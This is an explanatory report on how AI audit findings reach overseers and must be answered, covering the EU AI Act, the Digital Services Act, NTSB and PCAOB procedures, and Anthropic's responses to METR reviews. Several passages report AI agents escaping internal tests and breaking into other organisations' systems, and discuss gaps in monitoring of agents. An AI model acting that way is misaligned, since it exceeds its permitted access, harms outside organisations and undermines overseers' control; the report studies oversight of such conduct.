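Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to keep information from other AI developers. That reason doesn't apply to a full copy for the government, because the officials reading it would be bound to secrecy and would not be training a competing model. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the whole report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, while the public could get a summarised or redacted version.

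An overseer that receives reports on several developers can also compare them. An official who has read four other companies' reports can tell whether a gap like the unmonitored research cluster in the earlier example is normal, which the public can't do. The official might also notice that similar misbehaviour followed the same training method at two companies that wouldn't have told each other about it.

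Unlike customers and reporters, a government overseer may have the legal power to respond to a finding by demanding documents, testing the model, or ordering the developer to fix the fault.

### What different overseers can do

An overseer that only receives reports depends on what the auditor found and what the developer did not redact. It can raise a finding with the developer in private, but the developer can ignore it. Illinois officials will be in nearly this position because they will normally receive only the redacted copy.

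An overseer that can demand information can ask about what the report leaves out, such as how many agents run on the cluster. If it can also test models, it can check the developer's answers itself. But the developer is obliged to do something about the cluster only if the overseer can order changes. An overseer that can order changes but can't test models would have to rely on the developer to say whether it had made them.

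### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments can test AI models but have no power to demand access to them. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Both were called "AI safety institutes" until their governments renamed them in 2025. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release.

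These arrangements are still voluntary. Neither Parliament nor Congress has given its institute the legal power to demand a model, order a fix or delay a release. The institutes can still help developers, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. Developers have fixed faults that the institutes found.

Even a government institute may not get enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute was one of the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute can ask for more time but can't force the developer to grant it, and it might lose early access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report.

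### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives an overseer all the powers that the two institutes lack. EU member states and the European Commission share enforcement (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which the Act calls "providers". Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms) and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

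The main powers come from four articles of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | The information is necessary to assess whether the developer complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | Information under Article 91 is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
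| 93 | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate, and an order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure, intentionally or negligently |

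If an auditor's report on the unmonitored cluster reached the European Commission, *Article 91* would let officials ask the developer which computers its monitoring software covers and set a deadline for the answer. The request would have to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

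*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answer is not enough, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The panel can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert about a systemic risk.

The article itself mentions only access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, gives the details. The Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, the kind of access that OpenAI promised its evaluators but did not give them. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation,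 and the Commission can fine it for refusing access.

The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging that would record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Private auditors who work on a developer's computers normally don't have this protection.

These powers are still incomplete for an audit of a whole company. Article 92 covers access to a *model*, and neither it nor Article 91 mentions interviews with staff. The Commission could request the cluster's logs as information, but it would have to know they were worth requesting. The AI Office has partly made up for this with a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

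### Experts, orders and fines

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, either from the scientific panel or after an open call. A developer may object in writing that an expert lacks independence or competence, but the Commission chooses, so the developer can't pick a lenient expert.

Finding suitable people is harder. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and most other organisations with experience of frontier models have had such contracts. The Commission may still appoint these experts, which is sensible, since a strict ban could exclude nearly everyone who has done this work.

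Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but these deal mostly with documentation, copyright and legal representation. That power does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Even a thorough report from a private auditor could not replace an Article 92 evaluation, though it could persuade the Commission to begin one.

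Oddly, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition, only the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. But this power is of little use against the monitoring gap, because the agents on the cluster may run on a model that the developer uses only internally, which can't be withdrawn from the market.

The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the case. The developer might commit to start monitoring the cluster by March. If it broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

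Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but these requests work as orders because a refusal can bring a fine under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

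Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. For example, it can keep a model off the market if an initial look at the case suggests a violation.

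### Confidentiality under the AI Act

Developers would resist these powers much more if the Commission published what it learned. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe how the Act limits sensitive information to narrower audiences and protects it with confidentiality rules. Authorities can see the technical documentation, companies that build on a model get the information they need for their products, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

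The Commission, its staff and its experts must protect trade secrets. Developers may try to claim this protection too broadly, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secret claims among the obstacles to enforcing the Act. The implementing regulation handles this well for documents in formal proceedings by letting the Commission set a deadline for a company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a real secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the company at least a week to object.

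This is close to the arbitration that the voluntary agreements of 2026 lack. Anthropic's single general sentence about its redactions would probably not satisfy a demand to justify each one. But the rules exist mainly to let an accused company see the evidence against it while protecting other companies' secrets. They don't entitle the public or the auditor who first reported the problem to see anything.

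### The information requests since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Commission sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and the other, about safety and security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It did not name the recipients.

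The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have made them sound optional. A company can ignore a simple request under some other parts of the Act, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer.

The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft and how they monitor them after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. Nemko sells assurance services, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has confirmed that the Commission asked how companies use outside experts. An evaluator cannot compel a developer to reply, but a developer that set aside its advice would have to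 tell the Commission so or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

The Commission's public language became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself.

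On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

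OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, no order or fine had followed, and the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

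The powers were four months old, so it is too early to call this a failure, but developers can release a new model in that time. The case may also be difficult to win, because the Act exempts some research done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome would also affect whether the Commission could act on a gap in internal monitoring like the one in the earlier example. If the Act doesn't cover internal use, the AI overseer with the fullest powers could not use them on some of the riskiest systems.

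### An experiment with auditors who reported to a regulator

Nobody has measured whether reporting to an overseer makes AI audits more honest or AI developers safer. The best evidence comes from a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year and to send the report to the state's pollution control board, which could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The board could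 therefore learn very little from the reports about which plants were polluting.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward or punish its auditor.
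- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings soon afterwards. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary). This modest reduction came mostly from the plants that had polluted most.

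Because the plants were chosen at random, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison of companies in *Gender Shades*. It shows that the same kind of report to the same regulator can be nearly worthless or quite informative, depending on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. But it tested the changes together, so it can't show clearly how much each contributed.

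### What carries over to frontier AI

Central payment would carry over best to AI auditing. An overseer could charge each frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors from the proceeds, which works as well with six companies as with 473. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors paid from a central fund might still need developers' goodwill to get other work.

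Random assignment is harder when few auditors are qualified. Some would have conflicts of interest with particular developers, and some might specialise in biology or cybersecurity, which could leave only two or three suitable for a given audit. A draw from so few is not very random, and each developer would meet all of them within a few years. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for a harsh report, which is probably the more important benefit.

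Back-checks need the most adaptation. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar reading, but it can't so easily repeat a judgement about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. If there are six audits a year, checking a random fifth would mean checking about one. An overseer would do better to recheck a small part of every audit, by rerunning one test or comparing the auditor's account of the monitoring software with the logs. The auditor should not know in advance which part. Paying auditors for accuracy would make sense only for the rechecked parts, because nobody knows the right answer to the rest.

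Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

### Capture, expertise, politics and secrecy

An overseer may come to serve the companies it oversees, which scholars of regulation call capture. This can happen without bribery. Officials who deal with the same few companies every week may adopt their view of what is reasonable, depend on them for technical explanations, or hope to work for them at a much higher salary. All of these conditions exist in frontier AI. The structured dialogue under the AI Act creates another opportunity for capture, because a developer can privately negotiate commitments that end the case.

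Waiting periods before officials and experts may join a developer would help prevent capture, and Brundage and colleagues want them for auditors moving in either direction. The EU's implementing regulation contains no waiting period for the experts who evaluate models. An overseer is also harder to capture if it can't control all the information it receives. The EU's scientific panel can issue alerts about systemic risks, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Auditors' reports are another source, provided the developer doesn't choose the auditor.

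An overseer also needs expertise, which governments struggle to hire. Its job is easier if private auditors do most of the examining, as Brundage and colleagues prefer, because judging an audit takes less work than carrying one out. But judging still takes skill. New York City's officials missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors later found in published hiring audits. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can bring in experts for a single case. The signatories of an open letter described by Uuk, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that this is not enough yet, because the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

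Political interference is a more difficult problem, since overseers belong to governments with other goals. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. The Commission also negotiates with Washington about trade, so it could have reasons to delay a strong case. A government could also use a confidential report to punish a company that had criticised it. The right to appeal to a court protects developers fairly well against such punishment. It does much less to prevent political delays, because a court can review a fine but usually has nothing to review when officials quietly decide not to act. The AI Act allows five years to impose a fine, so officials can at least revive a case that was postponed for political reasons. Each formal request for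 information restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten.

Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to notice. If an overseer receives a report on the unmonitored cluster and nothing more becomes public, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed the gap within a week or nobody read the report. The Commission would not name the companies that received its first requests. New York's state auditors could check the city's work because the hiring audits were public. Reports to an overseer would be confidential, so nobody could check the overseer's work in the same way unless the law gave them access.

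Legislators could give that access to a public audit office or a parliamentary committee that meets in private. The overseer could also publish figures that reveal no technical secrets, such as how many serious findings it received in the past year, how many of these findings have been corrected, and how long the oldest unresolved one has been open. With only six developers, reporters might guess which company an unresolved finding concerns, but the company could end the speculation by fixing the fault.

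## Duties to answer and correct findings

Most government bodies that oversee AI can't order a developer to fix anything, and one that can may decide not to. Under a duty to respond, once an auditor delivers a finding, the developer has to answer it by a deadline, even if no official decides to act.

The weakest duty to answer a finding requires the developer only to confirm receipt, and the strongest requires it to stop what it is doing. The table applies five such duties to the unmonitored research cluster in the earlier example.

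| Duty | What the developer must do about the cluster | Who decides if developer and auditor disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Confirm in writing that its managers have received the finding | Nobody has to |
| Give reasons | Say whether it will extend the monitoring and, if not, why not | The developer |
| Correct by a deadline | Close the gap by 1 March | An overseer, arbitrator or court |
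| Have the correction verified | Let an outsider confirm that the software now covers the cluster | The verifier, subject to appeal |
| Stop until corrected | Run no agents on the cluster until the monitoring works | An overseer or court, at short notice |

### How much each duty demands

A developer's written acknowledgement of an audit finding shows when its managers knew about the problem, though it doesn't fix it. If an AI agent on the developer's computing cluster later breaks into another company's systems, the managers can't claim in court that they never received the report.

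A duty to give reasons forces the developer to take a position. It might reply that the agents on the cluster have no internet connection and that engineers read a sample of their transcripts every week. That could be a good answer, and the auditor may have overlooked it. Even a poor answer is easier to challenge when it is this specific than a statement that the company takes monitoring seriously. But the developer still makes the final decision, so the duty only works if the developer minds giving bad reasons to whoever will read them.

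Under a duty to correct, the developer can no longer settle a finding by disagreeing with it. Someone else has to decide whether the fault exists, whether the proposed remedy is good enough and how long the work should take. The duty also has to require the developer to fix the underlying fault. Otherwise, a developer that promised to monitor every agent and failed to do so could comply by deleting the promise.

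Unless someone else verifies a repair, the only report on it comes from the developer. The original auditor would know where to look, but a different auditor would have no stake in defending the original finding. Either could check the cluster by starting a harmless test agent there and seeing whether the software flags it. Other faults take much longer to check. If the finding is that employees are afraid to object to a release, nobody can confirm an improvement until after a few more releases.

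A developer ordered to stop an activity has a financial reason to resolve the finding quickly, because it loses money every week if its computing cluster has to stand idle. Under the other duties, it saves money by putting off the work. A stop order based on a mistaken finding would cost just as much, so the developer needs a fast appeal.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work voluntarily and decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar points out that OpenAI quarantined the internal model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, and the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes what it changed afterwards, including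 a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

Casar asked whether Anthropic would pause comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished an independent review of its incidents. Because Anthropic's reply had not addressed a question from 10 August, he asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in the test environments before 23 July. A letter from a member of Congress, unlike a subpoena, creates no duty to answer.

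### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires large companies to respond to a private auditor. It makes online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess and reduce the risks their services create. Regulators can't easily tell whether what platforms publish about this work is reliable. Zornetta (2026) regards the audits that Article 37 requires as one of the law's most significant attempts to solve that problem.

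Under Article 37, each platform must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions, and it may not obstruct or unduly influence the audit. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and say how soon the platform should take them.

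The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. According to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must "take due account" of the recommendations and set out how it will implement them. It may refuse a recommendation, but must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken to deal with the violation. The audit report goes to the Commission and to the authority in the platform's home country, and the platform must publish it within three months of receiving it. EU Reporter adds that auditors and platforms must both use fixed templates so that readers can compare services.

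X (2025), formerly Twitter, dates the audit report 1 September 2025 and its own response September 2025, so it seems to have met the one-month deadline. The audit report was then still "to be published". If X received it on the day the auditor adopted it, the public could have had to wait until 1 December to see it. Until it was published, the Commission could act on the findings but customers and researchers couldn't.

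On the scale above, the DSA imposes a duty to give reasons, backed by a duty to correct. A platform can reject an auditor's recommendation, but it must still meet the legal obligation that the auditor thinks it has violated. If an auditor says that a platform's complaints system is too slow and recommends hiring 200 moderators, the platform may answer that better software will solve the problem. If the software doesn't, the Commission can still find that the platform has broken the law and fine it, whether or not the auditor was right about the moderators.

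This arrangement would carry over to AI only where developers have legal obligations that an audit can check. The EU's AI Act imposes some. Elsewhere, auditors often check a developer against its own policy, and a developer that refuses a recommendation may have no other obligation to meet.

### What the first DSA audits found

Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes the results but finds some of the disclosures useful, including the benchmarks platforms had set for their own compliance. These benchmarks can decide the outcome of an audit, because the DSA uses general words such as "timely" and "diligent" that someone has to define before an auditor can measure compliance. If a platform defines a timely answer to a complaint as one within 30 days, an auditor who accepts that definition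 could give a positive opinion to a service that keeps users waiting for four weeks. Publishing the benchmark at least lets outsiders object to it.

The opinions improved in the second year, according to KPMG (2026), which sells audits itself:

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

This could have happened because platforms carried out the recommendations, because they wrote easier benchmarks, or because auditors became more lenient towards clients they hoped to keep, as inspectors have in other industries. The percentages alone don't show which of these happened. To find out, someone would have to take each negative opinion from the first year, read what the platform promised in its implementation report, and check whether the service had changed. The fixed templates make such a study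 feasible.

KPMG also says that the Commission's investigations still limit the overall conclusions. A private auditor has good reason to be cautious about a question that the regulator is about to decide, but that caution may make an audit least informative about the most disputed parts of a platform's conduct.

### Safety recommendations in transport

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train derailments and other accidents. It can recommend changes but can't order them. Federal law partly makes up for this. Under the statute published by GovInfo, the transport secretary must respond formally in writing to each recommendation within 90 days, choosing to adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse.

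Under Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), a Secretary of Transportation who adopts all or part of an NTSB recommendation must include a proposed timetable in the response, and one who refuses all or part of it must give detailed reasons. The NTSB makes the recommendations and responses available to the public. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the response deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB calls urgent. It also tells the department's agencies to send regular written updates on each recommendation until the recommendation is closed.

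The NTSB also rates the responses to its recommendations. *Aviation Recommendations*, from PHMSA, the agency that regulates hazardous materials in transport, lists classifications that include "Open Acceptable Response", "Open Acceptable Alternate Response" and "Open Unacceptable Response". The NTSB can accept an agency's alternative if it is better than the original recommendation, and it publicly labels evasive replies unacceptable. The DSA does not require auditors to label replies publicly.

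In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The responses to the recommendations that followed show that an agency can answer a recommendation without yet correcting the problem. The Air Current reports that the Department of Transportation and its inspector general agreed to audit the safety culture of the organisation that runs air traffic control. The NTSB had also said that the number of arrivals allowed per hour contributed to congestion at the airport. The aviation regulator replied that it was evaluating this limit and would decide on any change after an analysis in 2027. That answers the recommendation and may well be a sensible way to set a complicated limit, but the evaluation will end at least two years after the crash.

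When an agency doesn't act, the NTSB can take its case to Congress. For example, it wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. The NTSB published a comparison of two bills, showing that the ROTOR Act would require this equipment in all five kinds of airspace listed and the ALERT Act in none.

The NTSB has long said that recipients eventually carry out around 80 per cent of its recommendations, which is impressive for a body that cannot enforce them. But the figure includes recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which don't all have the same duty to reply, and recipients take many years to carry out some of them. It is better evidence for the influence of a respected investigator than for the effect of a 90-day deadline.

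Some of that influence would be hard to reproduce in AI. The NTSB is a permanent public body that can investigate the next crash without an airline's permission, whereas METR needs the developer's permission. The secretary of transportation also answers to Congress and has less reason than a company to fear that a frank reply will help a competitor or a plaintiff.

### Anthropic's responses to METR

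No law required Anthropic to respond to METR's reviews of its risk reports in 2026, but the reviews are detailed enough to show some of what a developer does with findings when responding is voluntary.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this.

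The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 49 per cent would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 per cent. The survey's title and wording may also have biased employees towards low answers. Even so, five of them initially chose a higher one. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR thought the report should have said that 15 people had given a low answer and one had not answered directly.

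METR's most important criticism was of Anthropic's argument that the model couldn't fully automate research. Even without full automation, progress could become dangerously fast if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. This was reassuring about Opus 4.6 but not about Anthropic's method, since months of public use can't help justify releasing the next model.

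Anthropic had plenty of time to respond. METR sent it an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. On 27 April METR sent two versions of the finished review, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both in May and advised readers to start with the original. In March it had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

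METR wrote the updated version of its May review in advance, to reflect two edits that Anthropic was expected to make in response to the original. Anthropic was to make clear that one employee had not answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. The updated version drops those two criticisms and keeps all the others, including the unhelpful answer options and the neglect of a partial speedup. Because it was written in advance, it doesn't establish that Anthropic made even those two edits.

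Anthropic made larger changes later. Those listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include an updated threshold for the automation of AI research and new rules on governance and review. In that report, Anthropic also addressed a partial speedup directly, claiming that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In September it began to publish figures on how much of its research AI leads, how many agents it runs and how it divides its computing power, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. Some of these figures come close to the earlier signs of progress that METR had recommended tracking, such as spending on the various inputs to AI research.

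Anthropic may have made these changes because of METR, or it may have already planned them. It said the new figures were meant to give the public visibility into the pace of AI development. If Anthropic had been required to answer each finding, it would have had to write next to each of METR's points what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. This would have taken very little work and removed the uncertainty.

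### The threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

The November review raised a more consequential disagreement over whether Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thought this was plausible, though it agreed that the risk was still low. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. If the models crossed the threshold in July, those steps were due then.

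Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He took no position on the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy and on new security and safety measures.

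A few weeks is a short time for a careful analysis, and it is less than the 90 days the transport secretary gets. But McCandlish chose the deadline and the form of the answer himself, and Anthropic would face no penalty for missing the deadline or not answering in that form.

More evidence might not settle the disagreement. According to Rodriguez, METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold of two falls within that range, an honest developer and an honest auditor can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. At present Anthropic decides what happens in the meantime, and it has a commercial reason to wait for certainty. A better rule for an early warning would be to treat the threshold as crossed once the auditor finds this plausible, unless the developer can show otherwise. Some precautions would then come too early, which seems acceptable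 when the precautions are better security and monitoring.

Anthropic can also change the threshold, as it did for chemical and biological weapons in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good scientific reasons for the new wording, but if an auditor had found that a model crossed the old threshold, that finding would now be about a rule that no longer exists.

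Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and notes that it commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice" of seeking comprehensive public reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now request an outside review of a risk report. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should at least do so next time. The trust could just as usefully insist that Anthropic answer any open finding under the old threshold before adopting a new one.

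### Whether binding duties give auditors too much power

Some people object that a duty to act on audit findings would turn private auditors, who are unelected and can be wrong, into regulators. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's comments led them to improve their methodology, although their conclusions stayed the same. A developer legally required to act on the first draft would have had to rely on the weaker methodology.

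Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, and only public authorities and courts can decide that it has broken the law. In its rules for these audits, the European Commission says the findings can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision" but treats them as one source among several. Recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) work in much the same way.

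Even when a developer can refuse a recommendation in writing, the auditor keeps some power over the developer. A refusal takes time to prepare and may be cited in a lawsuit, so the developer may accept a recommendation it thinks is pointless. An auditor is unlikely to abuse this power if the developer can replace it the next year. An auditor assigned by the government has less to lose, so the developer should be able to ask the overseer to remove a finding before the deadline for answering it.

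The objection is largely right about the stronger duties. A private auditor should not be able to impose a costly correction or shut down a research cluster on its own authority. It could report a grave danger to an overseer, which would have a few days to confirm or reject a temporary stop. This only works if the overseer has the legal power and the staff to make that decision. If it has neither, a contract could give the decision to an arbitrator, but the duty would then bind only developers that sign.

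### Whether they lead to box-ticking

A developer with forty findings and one deadline will probably begin with the easiest to close. METR's May review shows how this can happen even without a legal duty. The two changes METR expected needed a sentence and an adjective, while most of the rest needed a new survey or a new argument. A legal deadline could make this worse. Companies would have a reason to bargain over the wording of findings before the auditor delivers them, and auditors who want to be rehired could recommend changes their clients already planned to make.

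The objection is weak for some findings. If a developer extends its monitoring software to the cluster purely to satisfy an auditor, the agents there are still monitored. The objection is much stronger for findings about the quality of a company's reasoning. Anthropic could add a paragraph about partial speedups to answer the criticism that it had overlooked them, and a tracking system would record the finding as closed even if the paragraph was poor.

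Rating findings by severity would help. METR sorts its criticisms of risk reports into minor, significant and critical issues, according to how far each one undermines the conclusion. A law could require formal replies only to significant and critical issues, and leave minor ones to ordinary correspondence. The auditor should also say publicly whether each reply deals with the finding, as the NTSB does. A developer could still send empty replies, but its serious findings would then be publicly listed as unresolved.

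## Combining private reporting, deadlines and publication

An auditor or overseer can keep each finding private until a deadline and publish it only if the developer has not fixed the fault by then. The developer can therefore avoid bad publicity by fixing faults in time, which partly answers the objection that publicity discourages companies from looking for them. An American accounting regulator and software security researchers have used versions of this rule for years.

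### Twelve months for accounting firms

After Enron collapsed, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit American listed companies. In these inspections, the accounting firm is in the same position as the developer in an AI audit. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

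Its reports may criticise a firm's quality control, such as how partners supervise audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, receives these criticisms at once, but the public sees them only if the firm fails to deal with them within twelve months. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The firm has twelve months from the date of the report to show what it has changed. The PCAOB's staff expect firms with yearly inspections to send a preliminary plan within 60 days.
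2. The staff evaluate the changes and make a recommendation.
3. The Board decides whether the firm has dealt with each criticism.
4. A firm that disagrees has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.
5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

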